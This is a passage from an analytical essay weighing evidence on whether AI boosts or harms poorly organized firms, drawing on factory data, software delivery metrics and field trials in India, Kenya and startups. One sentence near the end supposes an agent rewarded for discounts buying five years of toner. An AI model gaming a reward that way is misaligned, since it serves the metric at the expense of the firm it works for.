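Marginal adopters were much less likely than average to keep their information in digital form, and more likely to be far from headquarters. McElheran and colleagues suggest that AI at these plants had worse data to learn from. Of all the findings in these factory statistics, this one comes closest to showing added harm at badly prepared firms, and it fits the earlier suspicion that bad data is one of the faults automation makes worse. But nobody rated the plants' processes before they adopted AI, and a plant with paper records may have been running well.

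### What older plants stopped doing

At plants at least 25 years old, the same method gives an even larger loss of 68 percent. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of it to these plants dropping structured management practices, such as setting production targets, tracking performance and tracing problems to their causes. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use lowered older plants' scores for these practices by 0.83 standard deviations. Non-managers reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets.

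They illustrate the value of such practices with an American car factory where workers on the line wrote problems on whiteboards. Managers used the notes to fix faults that affected everyone doing the same job. An older plant that replaces some such workers with sensors and prediction software may lose both their knowledge and the routine for collecting it.

The "half" is a rough estimate. The researchers multiplied the drop in management scores by the effect of such practices in an experiment at Indian factories, which gives a loss of about 32 percent, roughly half of the total 68 percent. But percentage losses compound, so management's share depends on which loss is counted first. If the loss of management practices comes first, it takes output from 100 to about 67, and other causes take it down to 32. If the other causes come first, they take output down to 48, and losing the practices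 removes only 16 more. Management therefore accounts for anywhere from a quarter to a half of the loss, even if Indian factories are a good guide to American ones. The researchers also seem to have inferred that plants dropped the practices by comparing plants in the 2021 survey, rather than observing any plant drop them.

If the explanation is right, it supports a different warning from the slogan. These plants had a low-tech process that worked, and AI displaced part of it, much as new software displaced Hershey's improvised storage and the Pittsburgh nurses' habit of preparing drugs at the bedside. A manager who carefully looked for faults before buying AI might have missed the danger of losing the whiteboard, because it worked.

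The loss at one plant may also overstate the loss to the firm that owns it. Plants whose firms used AI elsewhere were about 40 percent more productive, according to the same kind of estimate. That figure has the same weaknesses as the 44 percent figure, so it would be unwise to rely on only one of them.

### Profits at large companies

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) extend the record to 2025 for 510 of the largest American companies. They collected the paragraphs about AI from each company's annual report to the financial regulator and had a language model score them from 1 to 5. A company scores 1 if it shows no sign of using AI and 5 if AI is embedded across the business. In 2025, 11 percent of companies scored 5 and another 10 percent were using AI in production.

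They then compared companies with themselves over time. Net profit margin, which is profit as a share of sales, was 1 to 3 percentage points lower early in adoption and about 6 points higher where AI was deeply embedded. Splitting the companies makes this J-curve look less general:

| Stage of adoption | Profit margin, technology firms | Profit margin, other firms | Revenue per employee, all firms |
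| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring | +2.8 points | −1.7 points | −4.4% |
| Pilot or limited use | +2.7 points | −2.7 points | −5.0% |
| In production | +4.3 points | +2.4 points | −2.7% |
| Deeply embedded | +5.0 points | +12.6 points | −3.1% |

Technology firms had no dip. Other firms had one, but it was no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same sector and year. The 12.6-point figure is based on very few companies, since only 19 observations outside technology reached the top score.

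Revenue per employee was no higher in companies with deeply embedded AI, and it was measurably lower in the two early stages. A company can make more profit from the same sales per worker, for example by spending less on suppliers or contractors. AI may also have had little to do with the profits. Yu and colleagues call their results correlations and point out that profitable companies can better afford AI. Strassmann made the same point about computers in the 1990s.

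Another problem is that companies that credit AI with good results are more likely to get the top score, because to score 5, a company's report must present AI as a core part of its "strategy and financial performance". AMD has scored 5 since 2023, but it sells chips for AI, so its profits may come from other companies' adoption. Apple scored 1 in every year, including 2025. The scores partly measure how companies write about AI, and they don't measure how well the companies were organized before they adopted it.

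### What people do with ChatGPT at work

Usage records don't depend on what companies choose to say. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations. All five researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. Total output from the product grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among organizations that had joined by June 2025, so existing customers were using the product much more.

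Six months after an organization joined, its users came from every level and many departments. Engineers and other technical staff made up about 11 percent of weekly users at the average firm, and executives 9 percent. More than half of users asked for help with documents or technical writing in a given week. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

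This looks like people speeding up their own tasks while the process around them stays the same. If an accounts clerk drafts emails to suppliers in half the time, the invoice may still wait three weeks for a signature. But we can't confirm this pattern from the records, because they contain only messages and don't track what happens to an invoice. Chatterji and colleagues did not measure productivity or changes in how firms organized their work.

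In the deployment records, the median customer among American public companies had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median non-customer. Customers had also spent more per employee on research and administration in earlier years, even compared with firms of similar size in the same industry. This fits the theory of complements, since such firms may expect more from AI. Badly organized firms are therefore probably scarce among early users, and any lower return they get would be hard to detect in the averages.

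### Software development: faster coding, slower review

Software teams keep an automatic record of nearly every step of their work, which makes software development the best documented process that AI has changed. A developer writes a change and submits it for addition to the shared code, which is called a pull request. A colleague reviews it, automated tests check it, and the team releases it to customers. AI first sped up writing code. As with the insurer whose clerks got faster while its underwriters did not, work could pile up at the next stage.

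*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarizes research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that the gains associated with AI coding tools were smaller for projects and releases than for commits (saved changes to code). They also found more new applications in software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use. Some of the new applications may be taking users from older ones, and others may have hardly any users.

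The engineering analytics company Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives figures for the stages in between, based on records from 22,000 developers. It reports these changes associated with AI:

| | 2025 findings | 2026 findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +33.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
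| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |

Review takes more than five times as long, a rise of 441 percent. That could be from one hour to five or from two days to eleven, and only the second would matter much to customers. The bug figures are more worrying because, if both rows compare the same developers, bugs per task fell by about 10 percent in the 2025 findings but rose by about 15 percent in the 2026 findings. Faros also reports that incidents per pull request more than tripled.

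That would be worse than magnification, because the error rate would have risen along with the volume of work. Even so, Faros describes overall delivery as flat in 2025 and improving in 2026, so the teams may still have benefited overall. Faros sells tools for finding this kind of problem, and an incident can be anything from a slow page to a lost database.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, cites the same increases in pull requests and review time as the 2025 findings. Farrag's explanation is that teams don't specify precisely enough what the AI should build. This faulty process is a plausible cause, but a shortage of reviewers would produce the same delay even in a team with excellent specifications.

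Developers broadly report that their work has moved from writing code to reviewing it. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the software company JetBrains in which teams complained of pressure on reviews. Practitioners quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) thought companies should test job applicants on reviewing code instead of writing it. In a survey by Atlassian, another software company, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved a great deal in that year, so they are unlikely to have become less useful. Developers may have started to count the time they spend checking AI's work, or forgotten how long the work used to take.

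More automated tests would reduce reviewers' work, but tests miss some mistakes. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist supervising an AI agent that was writing scientific software. The agent's code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one calculation made no physical sense. The clerk who remembered paying an invoice last week was doing the same kind of checking.

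### How DORA measures amplification

DORA, Google's research program on software teams, has helped revive the slogan for AI. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) calls AI an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of high-performing organizations "and the dysfunctions of struggling ones". This is close to the line attributed to Gates, but DORA bases its claim on data.

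For this research, DORA collected survey answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative material, but not the teams' delivery records. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, the survey measures throughput (speed and efficiency) and instability (the quality and reliability of releases). DORA then estimates how the answers vary with AI use. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA as saying that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more "will report" higher effectiveness, better organizational performance and more instability.

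Those are average differences, which can't show amplification. Amplification depends on d in the earlier equation, which here is how much AI's effect changes with team quality. For AI to magnify dysfunction, struggling teams would also have to do worse with it than without it. Google Cloud (2025) does address d, claiming that the greatest returns come from good internal platforms, clear workflows and well-aligned teams. But the same people rated their platforms, workflows, AI use and results at the same time. As with McKinsey's survey, cheerful respondents who rated everything highly could create much of the pattern.

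In 2024, DORA's average results linked heavier use of AI to lower throughput and less stable delivery. In 2025, the link with throughput turned positive, but the link with instability remained. Better tools and more practice are both likely reasons for the change, although the surveys also differed in size, with about 3,000 respondents in 2024 and nearly 5,000 in 2025. An early bad result may therefore not be permanent, and the AI that firms use at the end of 2026 is much more capable than anything these respondents had.

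In May 2026 DORA published a further report on the return from AI. According to the DevOps Paradox podcast *DOP 365* (2026), the report describes a J-curve in which productivity dips for one to three months before rising. That dip is far shorter than the years McElheran and colleagues studied, which is plausible for a coding tool that needs no new machinery. A manager can at least use the timeline to set a deadline, because by DORA's account a team still slower after six months has a problem that waiting is unlikely to fix.

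Better evidence of unequal gains comes from records kept by CircleCI, a company whose software tests and releases code. In *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, Powell and Schmitt (2026) examined more than 28 million automated runs. Average throughput rose by 59 percent, but almost all of the increase came from the top teams. Fewer teams were turning their extra code into software that reached customers. This fits the lower-return claim well, but it isn't a clean test, because teams that gained a lot from AI will be near the top partly because of those gains. A better test would rank the teams by their throughput before AI and then compare their gains.

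### Deployments at Spotify and Klarna

Spotify changed its engineering process after it adopted AI. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development. The extra volume prompted Spotify to review quality controls across its engineering organization. It changed how it tests code, monitors running software and prioritizes work. It also expanded its capacity to roll back changes that cause trouble, and automated some maintenance.

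Hammer would have told Spotify to redesign first. Instead, Spotify sped up coding, found out which controls needed strengthening as a result, and strengthened them. The case is limited as evidence of success because Spotify supplied the figures and merged changes don't measure benefits to listeners. Spotify was also probably good at software before it had AI, so its experience is a poor guide for a firm with few tests and no quick way to undo a bad release.

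A company that orders everyone to use AI takes a bigger risk, since the order also reaches teams that would have waited. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same developers at one such company for 28 months, from working mostly without AI, through a company-wide mandate, to having AI tools write most of their code. It examines where the added work went, especially in code review. Following the same people removes the differences between keen and reluctant users that complicate the surveys. However, other changes at the company during those 28 months could also have affected the results, and because the mandate covered everyone, there is no comparison group of colleagues who were exempt.

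The same study cites research on 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who submitted about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Some of that difference may be because engineers use AI more often when they have a lot of code to write.

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the usual example of a reversal. McElheran and colleagues, citing a news article in a footnote, write that Klarna replaced large numbers of employees with AI chatbots and then had to hire people back because the quality was poor. If this is accurate, it is a case of added harm, at least for a while. They do not report whether Klarna redesigned its customer service for the chatbots, or whether the service had been any good before. A chatbot that handles simple questions well but angers customers with difficult ones would lead to the same news story whether the old process was good or bad, so the Klarna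 case is not evidence either way about automating broken processes.

There is even less systematic evidence on agents. In the records Chatterji and colleagues studied, nearly all the output came from ordinary chat, and agents accounted for little of it before April 2026. They cite a companion study by Johnston and colleagues of who uses OpenAI's coding agent Codex, how heavily and for what. Neither study tracks a process, such as paying suppliers, before and after an agent took it over.

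Chatterji and colleagues also cite Kim and Koning, who found that startups built around AI from the beginning are smaller than comparable startups, with fewer layers of management and a larger share of engineers. These startups are the nearest equivalent to the single-story factories that owners built once each machine had its own motor. Older firms can't easily copy them, and it is too early to know how many of the startups will last.

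## Field experiments

McElheran and colleagues needed an elaborate correction because factories choose whether to use AI. Random assignment avoids this problem. If researchers toss a coin for each of 500 firms and give a technology to those that get heads, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of good managers, rich firms, and managers who answer every questionnaire positively. Any later difference between the groups must come from the technology or from chance, and statisticians can estimate how big a difference chance would produce.

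Random assignment doesn't make up for a short trial or a bad measure of performance. Researchers also can't use it to tell whether the technology works differently in badly organized firms unless they rated the firms' organization beforehand.

Companies have almost never let researchers assign ERP or other enterprise systems at random. A company usually buys one system for everyone, often for millions of dollars, and few chief executives would leave that decision to chance. But governments sometimes introduce a technology district by district, which lets researchers randomize the order. Two older trials in India are the closest equivalent to a randomized trial of an enterprise system.

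### Time clocks and payment cards in India

In 2003, a survey in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan found that village health centers were closed 56 percent of the time, usually because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports a test of one solution. A local charity, Seva Mandir, put tamper-proof time-stamping machines in randomly chosen centers, and nurses had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day. The district health administration promised to cut the pay of any nurse who missed more than half of these days, and to suspend any who did so again in a second month.

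At centers with only one nurse, the monitored day was Monday. For the first six months, inspectors who arrived unannounced found the nurse present on 59 percent of Mondays at centers with the machines and 30 percent at the others. Over the next eight months, they found her present 43 percent of the time at both groups of centers.

The machines that recorded nurses' attendance stayed in place, but the administration found a way around them. Nurses could claim an "exempt day" for a meeting or survey work, and the supervisors who were supposed to check these claims allowed more and more of them. According to J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, staff quickly undermine such a scheme from the inside if supervisors have any discretion over the penalties.

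Seva Mandir had already tried strict monitoring in its own schools, where it halved teacher absence. A similar system therefore worked in an organization that wanted to enforce it and failed in one that didn't. This supports the lower-return claim, and here the return eventually fell to zero. It isn't evidence of added harm, because the nurses with machines did not end up measurably worse than the others. It also shows that short trials can mislead, since researchers who had stopped after six months would have reported a great success.

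The trial in Andhra Pradesh went much better, although it started with a terrible process. The state paid wages to villagers in a public work program, and officials stole part of the money, for example by claiming wages for people who had not worked. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) describes the trial, which randomized the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, introduced payment cards with biometric identity checks.

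After two years, only about half of payments used the new system. Even so, villagers received their wages six to ten days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. The share of the program's money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 percent, which implies that about 31 percent went missing under the old system. The villagers' time savings alone were worth slightly more than the new system cost.

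The state had also changed which organizations handled the money and moved the place of payment closer to the village. Muralidharan and colleagues found that payments arrived sooner throughout the villages that switched, whether or not a villager had a card, but that theft fell only among people who had one. They did not assign the cards and the reorganization separately, so the separate effects of each are less certain than the overall result. It is plausible that the reorganization sped up payments and the cards reduced theft, because a closer pay point saves time and an identity check makes it harder to collect wages for a worker who doesn't exist.

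The trial is good evidence against the idea that technology always makes a bad process worse, and it shows that a partial reform can bring large gains, as at Pacific Bell. The outcomes in the two states probably differed partly because supervisors in Rajasthan could override the machine by approving an exemption, while a dishonest official in Andhra Pradesh had no easy way around the identity check.

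### Startups shown how others had reorganized

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether reorganizing work makes AI more valuable. The 515 startups in the study were in an online program run by the business school INSEAD, and the median team had four people. Every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*).

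According to Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, 255 startups used weekly one-hour workshops to study companies that had reorganized their work around AI. The other 260 used theirs to learn general methods for starting a business, such as how to decide who its customers are.

One example in the AI workshops was FazeShift, a startup that helps businesses collect the money their customers owe. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes the usual process as eight steps, with clerks carrying data between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website. FazeShift had AI run the whole sequence and send only the unusual cases to people. Another startup, Ryz Labs, changed the order of its work by giving the same product idea to several AI coding tools at once, so that customers could try different versions in a single session. FazeShift, by contrast,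 seems to have automated most of the existing steps, and Hammer would probably have asked whether all eight were needed.

Startups that saw these examples reported an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44 percent more than the other group's 6.1. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They planned to raise 39.5 percent less outside investment, while their demand for labor stayed the same.

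The revenue figure is for the group as a whole and is a poor guide to how much a typical startup gained, because Kim and colleagues found the largest gains at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose each group has 100 startups, of which 55 have no revenue and 40 earn $1,000 each. The remaining five earn $20,000 each in the control group and $45,000 each in the treatment group. The treatment group's total revenue is then $265,000, about 1.9 times the control group's $140,000, although 95 of its startups earn no more than they would have otherwise.

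The startups that finished at the top were not necessarily ahead at the beginning. Nielsen reports that the gains were not strongly concentrated among startups that had started out ahead. thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, adds that the effect on winning customers was somewhat larger among firms that started with none. So this trial provides no evidence that AI widened the gap between firms that were already doing well and firms that were not.

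Some of the results are less secure than others. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan Kim and colleagues registered when the trial began, lists revenue as a secondary outcome. One of the three main outcomes was whether each startup would still be operating six months after the program, which they could not yet have known when they published their results in March 2026. An effect on a secondary outcome can still be real, but startup revenue is so uneven that a few lucky firms can move the average a lot.

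The startups also reported their own progress each week. Founders who had just spent an hour hearing about uses for AI may have become better at noticing and reporting their own uses. Two reviewers checked each reported use and removed duplicates, which reduces exaggeration but can't recover uses that the control group forgot to mention. thinkingaides points out that the trial counted tasks without measuring their quality or error rates. A founder who replaces a designer with AI may finish more designs, but with mistakes that customers find only after the trial has ended.

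Kim and colleagues randomly assigned the workshops, not the redesigns. Some startups that saw the examples may have redesigned nothing, and others may have benefited mainly from the encouragement to try AI in more places. Nielsen therefore overstates the result in saying that startups earned 90 percent more by redesigning their workflows from end to end.

The trial supports the theory of complements but doesn't quite prove it. Every startup had AI, so the comparison measures the value of better ideas about organization to a firm with AI, which is c + d in the earlier equation. Isolating the interaction, d, would require two additional groups, both without AI, only one of which received advice on reorganizing. Without those groups, the trial also can't show whether AI helped or harmed the startups in the control group. It therefore supports the lower-return claim only indirectly, by showing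 that firms with the same AI got less done when they had less guidance about where to use it.

### Adding AI to work as it stood

Other experiments left the organization of work mostly unchanged. Microsoft's Copilot adds an AI assistant to the email, meeting and writing programs that office workers already use. A six-month experiment gave access to a random subset of 7,137 workers at 66 firms. In the second half, the workers who used Copilot, 80 percent of those with access, spent two fewer hours a week on email. They had been spending nearly 12. They also worked less outside regular hours.

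Apart from these savings, the researchers detected no change in the number or kind of tasks people did. Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before and spent as long in meetings. This makes sense, because workers can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting.

Few of those colleagues had Copilot. Even among the workers with the highest share of close colleagues who had it, that share averaged only 37 percent. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving individuals a tool, but not the effect of giving it to a whole department that then changes its routines. It is evidence that adding AI to existing work saves time, and it gives no sign of added harm. But the researchers did not measure what the two hours were worth to the firms, and they could not test whether redesigning the work would have brought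 more, because no group did so.

Experiments at a large online retailer provide clearer evidence of business gains. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments that the company ran between September 2023 and June 2024. In each, the company added generative AI to one process for randomly chosen customers or products and left prices and the rest of the process unchanged.

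| Where the company added AI | What it replaced or supplemented | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions before a purchase | No live help | Sales up by as much as 16.3% |
| Interpreting searches | Ordinary search software with word-by-word translation | Sales up by about 2–3% |
| Writing product descriptions | Mostly human work | Sales up by about 2–3% |
| Writing titles for Google advertisements | Mostly human work | No detectable change in sales |
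| Disputing refund claims made through banks | Mostly human work | 15% higher success rate |
| Translating live chats | Mostly human work | 5.2% higher customer satisfaction |

The remaining experiment was on marketing messages, another advertising process. The gains came mainly from more people buying, rather than from customers buying more at once. Customers did not return more products or give lower ratings, so the AI does not seem to have led to bad purchases.

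These results are hard to reconcile with the advice that a firm must always redesign its work first. The company left its processes largely as they were, and AI still raised sales in most of them. The largest gain came where the existing service was weakest and customers had nobody to ask before buying. This suggests a negative interaction for this kind of fault, with AI adding more where the old service was worse. But the chatbot filled a gap instead of automating a bad step, so the slogan probably doesn't apply to it.

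The company had chosen these seven processes because managers thought they were promising, so its other processes might have gained less. Two of the researchers worked as consultants to the company and a third was an employee. Some of the extra sales may also have come from competitors. However, the experiments involved up to tens of millions of customers or products, so Fang and colleagues could detect changes of 2 or 3 percent, which would be too small to detect in a trial with 515 startups.

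In the best-known study of AI in customer support, the job also stayed much the same. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published data on 5,172 support agents at a software company. An AI assistant followed the agents' text chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. The newest and least skilled agents gained most, improving in both speed and quality. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

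The company gave the assistant to agents at different times, and the researchers compared those who had it with those still waiting. This was not a randomized trial, so if managers first gave it to teams that were about to improve anyway, the 15 percent estimate is too high. A large data set doesn't correct that bias, but following the same agents before and after they got the assistant accounts for any lasting differences in their ability.

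The customer support study is evidence against added harm from AI in a process that a firm has left unchanged. Although the weakest workers gained most, the study doesn't test the claim that badly organized firms get lower returns, because all the agents worked for one company.

### Kenyan entrepreneurs

The strongest experimental evidence that AI can leave weak businesses worse off comes from a study in Kenya, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the study covered 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. Half could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for business advice over WhatsApp, while the others received ordinary training guides from the International Labour Organization.

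Over about two and a half months, the researchers found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that were doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those that were doing well may have done more than 15 percent better. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of about 2.5 percent, which would be very hard to detect in the accounts of small shops.

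Otis and colleagues recorded performance before anyone received the assistant, so they could not have sorted the businesses with hindsight. Shops often recover after a bad month and slip back after a good one, but random assignment rules this out as an explanation because it would have happened with or without the assistant.

The weaker owners asked similar questions to the stronger ones and got similar advice, but they followed different suggestions. Columbia Business School reports that they were more likely to follow generic ones, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. These can cost money without addressing the reason a business is struggling. A café that loses customers because it often runs out of food will still lose them after cutting its prices, and it will earn less from those who stay. Stronger owners tended to choose advice that suited their situation.

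Of the experimental results, this one looks closest to the lower-return and added-harm claims. The most certain part is the gap between weak and strong businesses, which is more than 0.2 standard deviations. The loss at the weak businesses is a little less certain, partly because the researchers compared the assistant with training guides rather than with nothing. If the guides helped weak owners, some of the 10 percent loss is a benefit the AI group missed rather than harm from the AI. But a printed guide is unlikely to have raised a shop's earnings by anything close to 10 percent.

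The assistant also gave advice rather than automating a process, and a person decided what to do with that advice. A business can perform badly because of a poor location rather than a bad process. The experiment therefore shows that AI advice can harm struggling businesses, which is slightly different from showing that automation harms firms with broken processes. The harm seems to have come from poor judgment about which advice to follow.

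### Leveling within firms and widening between them

In the call center, AI helped the weakest workers most, while in Kenya it helped the strongest business owners and seems to have hurt the weakest. These findings are compatible. The call center study compared workers in the same firm, who share a manager, a set of records and a list of approved answers, but the Kenya study compared firms, which differ in all of these.

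Take two invented call centers, each with equal numbers of new and experienced agents. Center A has accurate records of how to solve customers' problems, and Center B's are out of date. Both install the same AI assistant, which uses these records to suggest replies. The table gives the number of problems an agent solves per hour:

| | Center A before | Center A after | Center B before | Center B after |
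| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New agents | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Experienced agents | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.95 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

New agents gain most at both centers. The gap between new and experienced agents shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3 at Center A and from 0.8 to 0.6 at Center B, but the gap between the two centers' averages grows from 0.5 to 0.85. AI therefore makes workers within each firm more equal and the firms less equal, and a researcher with data from only one center, or with only the averages, would see just one of these effects.

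The kind of work probably matters too. A support agent is dealing with a specific problem and usually learns within minutes whether the suggested reply worked. A shopkeeper who cuts her prices may not know for weeks whether it was a mistake, and by then other things will have changed. The agent's employer has also done much of the selecting for her by choosing the tool and its uses, while a lone trader has to do this herself. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan experiment, says there is some evidence that adding human coaches to the AI advice helps, which fits this explanation.

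The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it with both kinds of comparison in one experiment. The customer support study covered a single company, so it can't show whether a worse-run company would have gained less. The startup trial adds little, because its results spread out at the top but not according to which firms were ahead at the start. The evidence that AI widens the gap between strong and weak firms therefore comes mostly from the Kenyan businesses and from observational statistics such as CircleCI's.

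### From small firms to large ones

A four-person startup is a poor model for a large company that wants to redesign its purchasing. The startup has few old systems to replace and no separate accounts department to persuade, and its founders can quickly change how everyone works. The founders in the study had also applied to a program about AI because they wanted to use it. The Digital Data Design Institute concludes that leaders should not put "digital band-aids on legacy processes", but most of the startups Kim and colleagues studied were too young to have many. They were designing their work for the first time, which is easier than replacing an old process while still serving customers.

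According to thinkingaides, the researchers acknowledge that their findings might not apply to established firms, where the gains could be larger or smaller. A large company might gain more from a redesign because it has more handoffs and duplicated work to remove. But it also has more people who can resist the change, as the nurses' supervisors did in Rajasthan, or who know why an odd-looking step should stay.

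The main difference between the Kenyan traders and a large company is who makes the decisions. A company with several layers of management may reject bad advice before anyone acts on it, but if nobody does, head office can apply the same mistake in 300 branches at once. The finding most likely to carry over is that people with the same tool and similar advice can get very different results. The 10 percent loss is specific to small businesses and to an assistant based on GPT-4, which is much weaker than the models available at the end of 2026.

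The Copilot and retail experiments took place in established businesses, but they tested AI in existing work. None of these AI trials randomly assigned the redesign of an old process in a large firm, and none measured whether AI made a process harder to change later. They are therefore much more useful for testing whether automating a broken process lowers the return or adds harm than for testing whether it entrenches the process.

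A company with many similar branches could run the missing experiment. It would first rate each branch's process, for example by counting duplicate supplier records and measuring how long invoices wait, then randomly assign branches to get AI, a redesigned process, both or neither. Comparing the four groups would show whether AI and redesign achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, and the ratings would show whether AI harmed the branches with the worst processes. The payment card trial in Andhra Pradesh shows that an experiment on this scale is possible, and the time clock trial in Rajasthan is a good reason to run it for longer than six months.

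## Whether the lessons carry over to generative AI and agents

Most lessons about ERP and reengineering come from software that follows fixed rules and that a firm buys for everyone at once. Generative AI differs in both respects, and an agent that can choose its own steps differs even more. Several of these differences weaken the older lessons, but AI also creates problems that ERP never did, such as large volumes of easily produced text entering processes that relied on writing being slow.

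### Written rules or examples

To set up ERP, someone has to write down how the firm buys toner, who approves the purchase and what happens if a delivery is short. Many organizations can't describe their own work that well. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, wrote about "organized anarchies", in which goals conflict, people come and go, and members don't understand the organization's processes. Universities were their main example, but they thought the description fit part of almost any organization.

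"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" compares a decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. It calls a computer "an answer actively looking for a question". A good many AI pilots also start with the technology and then look for a use for it. The paper simulated ten decisions, ten decision makers and twenty problems under 324 combinations of workload, structure and timing. On average, the simulated managers made nine of the ten decisions but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. They often decided before a problem had come up, or after it had moved on to another decision. These results follow from the rules of the simulation, so they can't show how common such behavior is in real firms.

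Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School suggested in July 2025 that AI might let firms skip untangling their processes. His essay *The Bitter Lesson versus the Garbage Can*, published in One Useful Thing, describes research by Ruthanne Huising on teams that mapped what their company really did. The teams found whole processes whose output nobody used, and the chief executive put his head on the table when a manager showed him the map. Mollick then cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that AI systems built on human knowledge eventually do worse than general methods with more computing power. If that also holds for office work, a firm could show an agent what a good sales report looks like and let it find its own way to produce one.

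Mollick's evidence was one small test in which he asked two agents for the same chart of chess ratings. Manus's designers had written detailed instructions for how it should work, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent by rating its results. ChatGPT agent found better sources and made a working spreadsheet, while Manus's spreadsheet had errors. Mollick left open the possibility that organizations are too messy for training based on results to work.

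A reply, *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), objects that most organizations struggle to define good output. Chess has a clear winner, but firms argue about their targets and employees game them. The objection is serious for processes with bad incentives. If a firm rewards an agent for discounts off the list price, the agent may buy five years' worth of toner, just as the purchasing staff did. When an agent works from examples, describing the steps correctly matters less, but choosing the right goal matters more.

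Agents may also need some organization of their own. *AI & Humans* (2026) points out that Anthropic's lessons from building teams of agents, such as the importance of delegating well, sound much like the advice in classic management texts.

### How easily a firm can back out

Since a subscription is much easier to cancel than an ERP project, a manager can try a chatbot in one department and drop it if the results are poor.

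Agents connected to a firm's records are harder to drop, even if the firm pays for the AI by the month, because connecting them safely involves building a system around them. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) argues that making AI simple for users moves the complexity to other people in the firm. At the bank Morgan Stanley, an adviser gets a summary of a client meeting, a draft email and updated client records within about forty seconds. The bank needed data pipelines, controls on the model and an oversight group to make this possible, and someone has to maintain them. The consultancy BCG advises firms to let an agent only read records and make recommendations for 60 to 90 days before allowing it to change them. BCG also recommends test cases labeled by experts and a full record of each decision.

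The firm may also have laid off staff. Klarna's customer service chatbot handled 2.3 million chats in one month in early 2024, which Hasan and colleagues equate to the work of 700 agents. A company that had laid off that many agents could cancel its chatbot in a day, but it would need months to hire and train replacements.

### Workers who adopt AI on their own

Head office usually imposes ERP on everyone, but many workers started using AI without being told to. Mollick cited a figure that 43 percent of American workers had used it at work, mostly informally, to solve their own problems. Voluntary use should prevent some mismatches between tool and task, because workers know which of their tasks are tedious and can ignore a tool that doesn't help.

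A clerk with a chatbot can't remove a handoff between two departments. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the long-run value of AI to a firm depends on whether scattered individual use develops into an organizational capability. CIO South Africa's *Why the old BPR argument has returned* predicts that many large companies will get stuck before that point, using AI to summarize unnecessary meetings and automate approvals that should not exist.

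Private use of AI may even hide a bad process. Suppose a form requires a ten-page justification that nobody reads. Staff used to complain about writing it, but now a chatbot does it in a minute and the complaints stop. The manager loses the best evidence that the form is useless, so the form is likely to survive.

### Processes that relied on effort

Some processes work because writing takes time. An employer could once assume that an applicant who wrote a careful letter wanted the job. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that, before language models, workers who spent longer on an application wrote stronger proposals. This was true even among applications from the same worker.

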